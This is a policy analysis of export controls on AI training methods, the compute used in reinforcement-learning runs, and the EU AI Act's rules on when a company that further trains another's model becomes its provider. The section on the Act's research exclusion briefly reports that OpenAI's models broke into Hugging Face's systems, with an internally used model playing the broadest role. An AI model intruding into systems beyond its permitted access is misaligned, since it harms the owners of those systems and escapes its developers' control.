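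President Reagan largely adopted this approach in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded research, the government should normally classify it. Later administrations reaffirmed the directive, but it is presidential policy, so a president can replace it. Section 734.8 also allows more control than a strict reading of NSDD-189 would, because researchers can accept restrictions on unclassified work.

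The protection for published code comes more from lawsuits over encryption. In the early 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and officials said it needed a licence. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court objected that the system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not provide for court review. The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 before that happened. *Bernstein* therefore influenced policy but did not become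 a binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for students. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that code also does something when it runs, so the government may regulate it if the rule serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

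Under these cases, a written recipe for training agents has the strongest claim to protection, because it is ordinary scientific prose and mathematics. Reward code resembles Snuffle, and a court would have to weigh what it expresses against what it does. Weights are a harder case, because no person writes them and nobody can read them as an argument. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should still include First Amendment protections. Under the reasoning in *Bernstein*, that would mean clear criteria, deadlines for officials and quick access to a judge.

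### Europe and China

The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 has similar exceptions with different limits. Its control list does not apply to technology in the public domain or to "basic scientific research", which it defines as work to acquire new knowledge of fundamental principles, not primarily directed at a practical aim. Research on a better coding agent has such an aim. An American university's work could be exempt before publication if the university intends to publish it, but a European university's work might not be exempt until the results are public. This makes little difference at present, because the EU list has no entry for AI training methods either.

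Export controls have already affected publication in biology. In 2012 the Dutch government told the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing, in an American journal, how bird flu could become transmissible between ferrets. Fouchier applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed the licence, but an appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 without deciding that question. The American rule on manuscripts, by contrast, lets researchers send unclassified work to foreign journals.

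China's *Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* lists some AI techniques by name, and exporters need permission from the authorities for restricted technology. China added several of these techniques in August 2020, while ByteDance was under American pressure to sell TikTok. They include technology for personalised recommendations and for "interactive understanding" between people and machines. "Interactive understanding" is vague enough to cover parts of how a language-model agent learns to follow instructions, although the description does not mention RL.

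| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training methods on a control list | No | No | Not by name, though some AI entries are broad |
| Published information | Excluded, apart from certain encryption software and gun files | Excluded | Excluded from some dual-use controls; the technology catalogue has no general exclusion |
| Unpublished research | Excluded if intended for publication | Excluded if basic | No exclusion based on intent to publish |
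| Sharing with a foreigner inside the country | Can be a deemed export | Usually not an export | Can be an export under the Export Control Law |

China's rules on technology exports apply to transfers through trade, investment or cooperation. A developer who posts a training recipe for free arguably does none of these, and Chinese companies have published many of the best-known recipes. The authorities have focused more on sales of companies. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an agent developer founded by Chinese engineers, complied with laws including those on technology exports. China has more legal power than the United States to restrict agent-training know-how, but has mostly chosen not to use that power against open publication.

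### Proposals to narrow the exclusions

The American government could control unpublished know-how without changing either exclusion. It could add a type of RL environment or reward code to the control list, perhaps through the temporary 0Y521 category, which Mayer Brown suggests as a possible way to control AI models. To control a published recipe, it would have to list the recipe and add an exception to 734.7, as it did for encryption and gun files. An exception alone would have no practical effect on EAR99 recipes sent to ordinary recipients.

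Supporters of tighter rules can point out that publishing tasks and graders is irreversible, as the bureau did about publishing weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the controls can still work if they focus on the right chokepoints. Private sales of environments look like one, because each sale has a seller, a contract and an identifiable buyer.

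The training method GRPO and the corrected version in *DAPO* both came from China. American export rules would not have stopped either publication, even though Americans could use the results. Narrowing the exemption for published information in section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations would mainly restrict American authors, while foreign competitors would continue to publish and read one another's work. The restriction could still delay competitors if an American group discovered something they were unlikely to find soon, but the government would have to recognise the discovery before the group published it.

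Universities also object that controls could restrict what they teach foreign students. More than half of new computer science doctorates in the United States go to students on temporary visas. If Commerce listed general RL methods and removed the research exclusion, a professor might need a licence to explain an experiment to a foreign doctoral student in the same laboratory. If Commerce listed the methods but kept the exclusion, the laboratory would be protected only if it accepted no publication restrictions, so some groups might publish more than they would like to keep that protection.

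Export controls on training know-how would be especially hard for open-source developers to follow, because volunteers in several countries write frameworks such as verl together and the maintainers often don't know the contributors' citizenship. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) don't cover exchanges of code within a project once its files are public. If they did, a small project would need lawyers to accept a contribution, whereas a large closed laboratory already has lawyers.

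The rules on encryption are a milder model. After 2000, developers could publish encryption source code if they notified the government where it was, and since 2021 most have not had to send the notice. If collections of hacking tasks required a similar notice, officials would know what was available and defenders might get a little warning. No one could refuse permission, though, and the requirement would not stop a determined publisher.

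The case for a narrow rule is stronger where the training material teaches something dangerous. The control list already includes technology for intrusion software and dangerous pathogens, so Commerce could clarify when an environment, grader or trajectory contains it. Controlling such material after publication would still require a new exception and a defence in court. A hacking exercise for a university course may also look much like one for an attacker. But officials would be judging particular files, which is more manageable than deciding which general improvements to reinforcement learning to restrict.

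## How much compute reinforcement learning uses

Officials have to read particular training files to control them, whereas a rule based on training compute requires only a number. That number is hard to determine for reinforcement learning (RL). Published RL runs range from about 10^19 FLOP to more than 10^23, and Cursor seems to have used around 10^25 on further training of one open model.

### Published runs

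The smallest recent runs cost very little. One run in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) took 18 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or $36 at the rental price of $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes training an eight-billion-parameter agent on four H200s in about three days. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the costs of several small runs, including one for the mathematics model DeepScaleR that took 3,800 chip-hours on older A100s.

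Companies have published figures for larger runs. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) gives the hardware and duration for a coding agent. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) does the same for R1 and for R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason through RL alone. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) also gives a price. In *INTELLECT-3* (2025), Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues report using up to 512 chips. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues at Meta and several universities, reports the longest single run.

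The FLOP figures below are chip-hours multiplied by each chip's peak 16-bit speed and an assumed utilisation of 40%. Costs with an asterisk are based on an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The last column compares each run with the pretraining of the model it started from.

| Run | Hardware and time | Cost | FLOP | Share of base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary-writing model, 4 billion parameters | 3 H100s, about 6 hours | $36* | 2.6 × 10^19 | Unknown |
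| Qwen3-8B agent | 4 H200s, 3 days | $580* | 4 × 10^20 | 0.02% |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | 3,800 A100-hours | $4,500 | 1.7 × 10^21 | About 1% |
| DeepSWE, 32 billion parameters | 64 H100s, 6 days | $18,000* | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.2% |
| INTELLECT-3 | Up to 512 H200s | Unknown | 1.2 × 10^23 per week at full size | Unknown |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 512 H800s, 198 hours | $200,000* | 1.4 × 10^23 | About 4% |
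| DeepSeek-V3.2, all post-training | Not published | Unknown | Over 3 × 10^23 | Over 10% |
| Khatri and colleagues' longest run, 8 billion parameters | 100,000 GB200-hours | Unknown | 3.6 × 10^23 | Perhaps half |
| MiniMax-M1 | 512 H800s, 3 weeks | $534,700 | 3.7 × 10^23 | Under 18% |

The share depends on the size of the base model as well as the length of the run. DeepScaleR used about an eighth as much compute as DeepSWE, but its share was much larger because its base model was so small. Khatri and colleagues' figure of "perhaps half" assumes that their model was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, a common amount for its size. MiniMax's figure is an upper limit because it compares the RL run with only the last 7.5 trillion tokens of pretraining.

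### Calculating DeepSWE twice

Together AI and the research team Agentica trained DeepSWE from the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, using RL alone. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%. The hardware formula gives

C = 64 chips × 518,400 seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

Together AI reports the number of chips and the six days but not the utilisation, so the 40% is an assumption.

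For the base, the model card of *SA-SWE-32B*, another agent trained from Qwen3-32B, gives 32.8 billion parameters. Alibaba, Qwen's developer, says it trained the Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion version processed all of them, its pretraining took

C = 6 × (32.8 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP

The RL run therefore used about 0.2% as much compute as pretraining.

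Counting tokens gives a much lower figure. Each of the 200 training steps used 64 tasks with eight attempts at each, or 102,400 rollouts in all. The developers tested the finished agent with a limit of 64,000 tokens per attempt. Suppose, generously, that every training rollout was that long. The model then generated 6.6 billion tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it about six more, so

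C = 8 × (32.8 × 10^9) × (6.6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP

This estimate leaves out most of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which could roughly double the total for such long attempts. Even with that included, the chips were doing useful arithmetic only about 10% of the time. Many chips were probably idle while the slowest attempts finished, since each step took 43 minutes on average and an attempt could spend up to 20 minutes generating text and another five running tests.

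If the token count is right, the hardware estimate is four to eight times too high. Other figures in the table may be too high for the same reason, especially for agents that spend much of their time waiting for tools. The error hardly matters for DeepSWE, because either estimate is a tiny share of the compute used to train the base model, but for a run close to a legal threshold it could determine whether the rule applies.

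### Generating rollouts and what to count

In pretraining the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. During RL the model writes the text itself, one token at a time. This is inference, the same work a model does when it answers a customer. For every new token, the chip reads the model's active weights from memory but does little arithmetic with each one. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and a single rollout needs only about one operation per byte. A chip would have to generate about 300 rollouts at once to keep its arithmetic units busy, and long rollouts often take up too much memory for that. According to *MiniMax-M1*, rollouts are often the main bottleneck in RL.

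Most of the chip time in a run can therefore go to inference even when most of the arithmetic goes to learning. Let P be the number of active parameters, G the number of tokens generated and f the fraction of those tokens from which the model learns. Then

C ≈ P × G × (2 + 6f)

Generation accounts for a quarter of the operations if the model learns from every token, half if it learns from one token in three, and more than three quarters if it learns from one in ten.

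Developers discard some rollouts. Senghaas and colleagues discard those for tasks that the model always solves or always fails, and those started with weights that are too old. DeepSeek leaves some failed rollouts out of the update if the model has changed too much since generating them, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2*. Counting only the updates would miss all the compute used for these rollouts.

Developers may also use compute to train or run other models. In the summary-writing runs, a third of the chips only ran a second model that scored the results. DeepSeek used RL to train separate specialists for six fields, including agentic coding and search, then used their outputs to train the final V3.2. Whether to count the specialists' training in V3.2's total is a matter of definition. The same is true of compute used to generate synthetic data. Epoch AI estimates that generating this data for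 Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pretraining the model.

Experiments can use more compute than the final run. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours in their study, and the longest run took 100,000 of them. A developer who follows their published recipe benefits from the other 300,000 chip-hours of experiments without repeating them.

Sometimes the work also runs on another company's machines. Cursor generated Composer 2's rollouts through Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others, on clusters in the United States and Europe. An auditor who inspected only the cluster that updated the weights would miss that compute.

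Even for R1-Zero, one of the best-documented runs, published estimates differ by a factor of five. Khatri and colleagues compare chip-hours and put its RL at 3.75% of pretraining compute. Epoch AI puts it at 20%, which would be about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. But the run used 512 H800s for 198 hours, which could perform at most 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 16-bit precision. Unless DeepSeek did most of the work at lower precision and almost without interruption, Epoch's figure is too high. Chip-hours are a safer basis here, although they include idle time.

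### Composer 2 and the compute of its base

A company that starts from an open model can use more compute than the original developer did. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from its base, Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). If the base accounts for a share *s* of the total, then

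own training ÷ base training = (1 − s) ÷ s

Cursor's own training of Composer 2 used three times the base model's compute (0.75 ÷ 0.25). For its successor, The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85% of the compute budget went to extra training and RL. If the other 15% was the base, Cursor used about 5.7 times the base's compute. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that both versions start from the same Kimi checkpoint, so the company's own training compute nearly doubled between them.

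Cursor has not published these amounts in FLOP, but a rough estimate is possible. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token. Moonshot trained the original Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and added about 15 trillion more for K2.5. Counting both stages, the base took

C = 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (30.5 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Cursor's own training would then be about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Composer 2 and 3.3 × 10^25 for Composer 2.5. If Cursor counted only Kimi K2's original pretraining as the base, both figures would fall by about half. Even then, Composer 2's own training would have used about 24 times as much compute as the MiniMax-M1 run.

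The total includes both RL and Cursor's continued pretraining on code, and the company has not said how it divided the compute between them. If RL made up a third of Composer 2's own training compute, it used as much compute as training the base model, and if it made up a tenth, it used 30% as much.

Cursor also hasn't said whether its percentages refer to operations, chip-hours or money. These shares could differ a lot, because Cursor did much of the arithmetic at 4-bit and 8-bit precision, at which a chip performs more operations per hour.

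### RL's growing share

DeepSeek's models show the trend most clearly because the company reports compute use for several generations. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, all of V3's post-training in 2024 took 5,000 chip-hours, about 0.2% of the 2.66 million used for pretraining. R1 used the same base model a month later. Training R1-Zero for 198 hours on 512 chips, training R1 itself for 80 hours and preparing the training examples took about 147,000 chip-hours in total, or 5.5% of the pretraining figure. For V3.2, at the end of 2025, the compute budget for post-training exceeded 10% of that for pretraining. DeepSeek said that too little compute for post-training was one reason open models trailed closed ones on hard tasks.

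The leading American laboratories publish less. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining made up 90–99% of total training compute when the EU was drafting the AI Act. It also thinks the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 probably used less than 10% of the compute needed to pretrain GPT-4o, its likely base model. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI then increased RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart with RL compute at about the same level as pretraining compute.

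In 2025 Epoch calculated that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. At those rates, RL compute that began at 5% of pretraining compute would overtake it in about seven months. Growth that fast can last only while RL is a small part of the total, because once RL takes up half of a laboratory's training compute, further tenfold increases require far more chips. The leading laboratories do not seem to have published the split between RL and pretraining for any 2026 model, so it is uncertain how far RL's share has grown since Grok 4.

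### Whether RL scales poorly

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that the gains from RL that take little compute were nearly over. His main evidence was a pair of charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1, which show how AIME scores rose with the compute used for RL and with the compute the model used to answer. Using 100 times more compute to answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for RL raised it only from 33% to 66%, or about 16 points for each factor of ten. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take roughly 10,000 times more RL compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this pattern, with the score rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased about 10,000-fold.

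Ord then estimated how much more RL compute would match the improvement from one generation of GPT to the next, which used to come from about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier research suggested that using about 1,000 times more compute for answering would give the same improvement. RL compute has to grow by twice as many factors of ten, six instead of three, so it would need to increase a millionfold.

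Scaling RL was still a bargain while it was small. If RL uses *r* times the compute of pretraining, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total by

(1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r)

The total rises by 9% with *r* = 0.01 and 5.5-fold with *r* = 1, the value xAI's chart suggests for Grok 4. Ord also argued that most of RL's benefit comes from teaching models to use much longer reasoning, which takes more compute every time the model answers.

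Commenters objected that RL raises the best score a model can reach however long it thinks, so comparing the two kinds of compute on a single benchmark misses much of RL's value. They also argued that some skills can only be learned by practising in an environment, and that training them may be worth most of the compute even if progress is slow.

One commenter gave a more technical reply, about the length of the answers. In DeepSeek's chart for R1-Zero, answers grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over 8,000 training steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. This could explain much of the shallow slope, and developers might improve it by controlling length. The commenter expected better training tasks to help as well, since laboratories had so far found it easier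 to add compute than good data. Ord accepted that longer answers were part of the explanation.

The millionfold figure is the weakest part of the case because it combines several rough conversions and extrapolates them far beyond the range of the charts. The charts cover one benchmark and omit the actual amounts of compute.

Khatri and colleagues' study, which appeared the same month, gives a more careful picture of how RL scales on mathematics problems. They fitted the model's pass rate R to the curve

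R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A the ceiling, C the compute, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B the steepness of the curve. With B = 1, the model has 91% of the gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at 100 times. Returns therefore do fall sharply in the end. The curve also proved useful for prediction. Fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of the longest run, it closely matched the results up to 100,000.

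But the ceiling depends on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a larger mixture-of-experts model matched the eight-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Ord was right to expect diminishing returns from a fixed method, but a better method or a bigger model may not follow the slope in OpenAI's charts.

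Later evidence from coding agents fits the objection about data. During RL, Composer began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and generated harder ones as the run went on. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 and scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, up from Composer 2's 73.7%. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from the added tasks or the added compute. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* also reports continued gains from longer training after the company added many more environments. However, Cognition sells the model and gives no compute figures. Its staff also noticed the model overthinking and checking its own work too much.

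Ord expected AI progress to slow somewhat as RL became expensive. METR instead estimates that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but it credits most of the acceleration to AI doing research, so the estimate is weak evidence about how efficiently RL itself turns compute into ability.

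## When a fine-tuner becomes a provider under the EU AI Act

Cursor says it put about three times as much compute into Composer 2 as went into the base model, Kimi K2.5. This raises the question of which company is responsible for Composer 2 under the EU AI Act. The Act requires providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to document them, and providers of the most advanced models must also test them for serious risks. But the Act does not say when a company that further trains another company's model becomes the provider of the new version.

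In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission set out when it considers a fine-tuner to be a provider. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission enforces this part of the Act and says it will follow the guidelines, so a company that disagrees with them may have to argue its case in court.

### Four steps to becoming a provider

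A company that has modified a model can work through the guidelines in this order:

1. **Is the result a general-purpose model?** The Commission's indicator is more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. There are exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify even at 10^24 FLOP.
2. **Does the company place it on the EU market under its own name?** Downloads, online access and apps with the model inside all count, even if they are free, as long as the company supplies them in the course of a commercial activity. Companies outside the EU are covered too.
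3. **Did somebody other than the original provider modify it?** Whatever a provider does to its own model after the main pretraining run belongs to the same model. DeepSeek's training of R1 from V3 would therefore not raise the question.
4. **Did the modification significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk?** Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. If the answer is yes, the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model.

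The third step is difficult when a company fine-tunes a model through an API, an online interface to a model hosted by another company. The customer may choose the tasks and write the reward code while the host runs the training. The Commission judges such cases individually and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the host never hands over the weights, it probably counts as the modifier of its own model. A customer who can download the finished weights and use them elsewhere is more likely to be the modifier. Supplying machines alone should not make a company the modifier. For example, Fireworks AI generated rollouts for Composer 2, but Cursor decided how to train the model and sells it.

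The second step is difficult when a company trains an open model only for its own use. Under the guidelines, a model counts as on the market if a company uses it for internal work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. An agent that maintains an online bank's software could qualify, but one that a laboratory uses only for experiments might not, because the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

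This exclusion drew attention after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI later reported that a model it used only internally played the broadest confirmed role. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that the Act does not apply to in-house models. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) calls the exclusion a structural gap in the law.

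### The one-third rule

Whether a change is significant is a matter of judgement, so the Commission added a number. A modifier should expect to become a provider if

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed threshold would cover minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. The standard estimate of training compute is 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In ordinary fine-tuning, P is the same for the modifier and the original developer, so the modifier exceeds the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did.

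RL doesn't fit this reasoning well. Most of its compute goes into attempts at tasks, and a modest set of tasks can keep a large cluster busy for weeks. If a model learns from every token it generates, RL takes about eight operations per parameter for each token. A run that generates G tokens passes the threshold when

8 × P × G > ⅓ × 6 × P × D, or G > D ÷ 4

Qwen3-32B was pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens, so an RL run on it would have to generate more than 9 trillion to cross the threshold. DeepSWE's run generated at most about 6.6 billion. The Commission also expects a modification above the threshold to have used a lot of data, which is one of its reasons for imposing copyright duties. That expectation may be wrong for RL, because the model writes most of the text it trains on.

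The one-third threshold is only an indicator. The underlying test is the change in the model, so the European Commission could in principle treat a company as a provider after a much smaller training run that gave a model a dangerous new ability. But according to the Commission's question-and-answer page, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that stayed far below the threshold would have a good argument that it had relied on this statement.

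### When nobody knows the original compute

Many developers don't publish how much compute they used. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold:

- **If the original is an ordinary GPAI model:** a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.
- **If the original is a systemic-risk model:** a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

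These are roughly the lowest thresholds the one-third rule could produce for models that entered each class because of their compute. A modifier who doesn't know the original model's compute can therefore face a much lower threshold than one who does. A third of the compute used for Qwen3-32B is about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, some 70 times the fallback for an ordinary model. The INTELLECT-3 run, at its full size of 512 chips, would have passed that fallback in about two days.

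A modifier can often avoid the fallback, because the number of parameters and pretraining tokens is enough to estimate the original model's training compute. But people who modify open models have less right to this information than customers of closed ones, because the Act exempts many open-source providers from the usual duty to give documentation to companies that build on their models.

### What counts as training compute

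The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For an ordinary model, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a systemic-risk model, and for deciding whether a model belongs in that class, it is the cumulative total, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

A company that modifies an ordinary model may therefore need to calculate two compute totals, a narrow one for the one-third rule and a broad one for the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

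| Use of compute | Narrow count | Cumulative count |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating changes to the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Generating rollouts from which the model learns | Unclear | Almost certainly |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples later discarded | Probably not | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | No |
| Training a reward model | No | No |
| Running a reward model during RL | Probably not | Unclear |
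| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | No |
| Model evaluations, exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | No |

The cumulative count resolves some questions that were open for DeepSeek-V3.2. The compute used to train DeepSeek's specialist models need not count toward the final model's total, but the compute used to generate their private outputs does. The abandoned American rule on model weights would have been stricter, because it sometimes included the compute used to train the teacher. Excluding research can also lower the total by a large amount, such as the compute that Khatri and colleagues used for their smaller experiments.

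The exclusion for reward models covers the compute used to train them, but the guidelines don't mention the compute used to run them when training another model. The general rule for cumulative compute seems to include this compute, because the reward models' scores help improve the other model, but a provider could argue that the exclusion covers it too.

### Why rollouts are unclear

The guidelines do not mention rollouts. A modifier who wants a low compute figure can say that only the learning step changes the weights, and that generating a rollout only produces text for that step to use as data. The Commission lists synthetic data generation under cumulative compute. This suggests that it does not think generating data contributes directly to updates, since it would otherwise have had less reason to mention it separately.

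The opposite reading is also reasonable, because in RL the current model must generate each batch before the next update. Many RL algorithms also use the probability that the model gave each token when it generated the rollout. On this view, generation is as much a part of the update as calculating the error. Rollouts that the developer discards would still be harder to include, since they contribute to no update.

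The choice matters most for runs near the threshold. Khatri and colleagues' longest run took about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps half as much as pretraining the model, so the threshold would be about 2.4 × 10^23. Suppose an outside company made the same run and sold the result:

| Tokens from which the model learns | Counting rollouts | Leaving rollouts out |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.6 × 10^23: above | 2.7 × 10^23: above |
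| One in three | 3.6 × 10^23: above | 1.8 × 10^23: below |

The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, which leaves more room for disagreement about a run like this. It could remove much of the uncertainty by adding a sentence about rollouts to the guidelines.

### DeepSWE and Composer 2

DeepSWE's training run used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the higher estimate, about 0.2% of the base model's compute. It would have needed to be about 180 times larger to reach the one-third threshold. It would also have stayed below the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but by a much smaller margin. Together AI released DeepSWE shortly before the Act's duties began in August 2025, but a company that did the same today would not become a provider under the one-third rule.

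Yet this run nearly doubled the model's score on SWE-bench Verified. It is debatable whether that is a significant change in capabilities, since the base model could already write software. But the run shows that an agent's skill can improve greatly with compute far below the Commission's indicator. A small run on hacking tasks would also go unnoticed unless the Commission relied on the underlying test.

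A modifier passes the one-third threshold whenever the base model accounts for less than three quarters of the total training compute. Cursor's own training compute was roughly nine times the threshold for Composer 2 and about 17 times for Composer 2.5.

Uncertainty about rollouts probably doesn't change this result. Even if Cursor's additional training had consisted entirely of RL, and the model had learned from only one token in ten, the remaining compute would be about 70% of the base model's. Cursor also used low-precision arithmetic, but the guidelines count operations equally at any precision. If Cursor's percentages refer to chip-hours, its share of the operations might be higher.

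Cursor sells Composer under its own name, so by the Commission's indicator it is the provider of both versions if it offers them in the EU. Its best objection might be that Composer is a coding tool, not a general-purpose model. The guidelines exempt models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, but they also treat code as a form of text, and an agent that reads instructions, plans work and writes explanations does much more than a transcription program. Because Composer started from a general-purpose model, Cursor would also have to show that training had removed most of that model's other abilities.

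### Whether a modified model can pass 10^25 in total

The guidelines say that if a company modifies a systemic-risk model enough to become its provider, the modified version is also a systemic-risk model. They don't directly discuss an ordinary model that further training alone pushes past 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The answer that follows is an inference from the Commission's counting rules, and the Commission has not confirmed it.

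When a developer starts from existing weights, the guidelines say that the cumulative total should include the compute used to train those weights. Fine-tuning always starts from existing weights. The modifier should therefore add the two amounts:

total = compute for the base + compute for the modification

By rough estimates, Kimi K2.5 took 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold. Cursor's training took about 1.8 × 10^25, bringing Composer 2's total to around 2.4 × 10^25. If Cursor's percentages left Moonshot's second training stage out of the base, its own training took only about 8.9 × 10^24. The total would then be about 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold only because it includes the base model's compute. Composer 2 therefore probably falls under the presumption, unless the estimate from Cursor's disclosed shares is badly wrong.

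Cursor could contest the presumption by arguing that Composer's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models, but it would have to supply evidence, such as benchmark results. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the class. Cursor's marketing could make the argument harder, since Composer 2.5 reportedly matches Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on coding benchmarks. But the Commission compares models with the most advanced ones at the time, and stronger models have appeared since.

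The two thresholds also leave a gap. Suppose a base model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the 10^25 threshold, but the second company is not a provider under the one-third rule because it added only 22% of the original compute. The original provider's model never passed 10^25, and another company's changes are not part of that model's life cycle. This can happen whenever the base model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. A chain of companies that each make small additions could also reach 10^25 without any of them passing one third.

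The Commission has two ways to close the gap. It could decide that the modifier significantly changed the model's systemic risk, even though the modification used a modest amount of compute. It can also designate a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, although somebody would still have to count as its provider.

### What a modifier has to do

A modifier who becomes the provider of an ordinary model has limited duties. The documentation has to cover only the modification, and the copyright policy and public summary of training content have to cover only the data used for it. For example, Cursor would not have to document how Moonshot pretrained Kimi.

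| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, open source | Systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | For the modification | Exempt | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | For the modification | Exempt | Yes |
| Copyright policy | For the added data | For the added data | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | For the added data | For the added data | Yes |
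| Representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission | No | No | Within two weeks |
| Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The duties for systemic-risk models are much heavier. The provider has to evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. It has to report serious incidents and protect the weights and the machines that hold them. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends.

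The Commission imposes the full set of obligations on modifiers because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risks. That is a good reason to make the modifier test the finished model. But some of the relevant evidence may be in pretraining data that the modifier has never seen, and an open-weight developer such as Moonshot may be unwilling to share it. The modifier of a closed model could negotiate for access, but someone who only downloaded the weights has less leverage.

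A company can also become a model's provider without doing much training. This happens if the original developer clearly excludes the EU market and the company builds the model into a product it sells there.

### The open-source exemption

A modifier who passes the one-third threshold can avoid several of these duties by releasing the model as open source. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The modifier must also publish the weights, architecture and usage information, and may not charge for the model.

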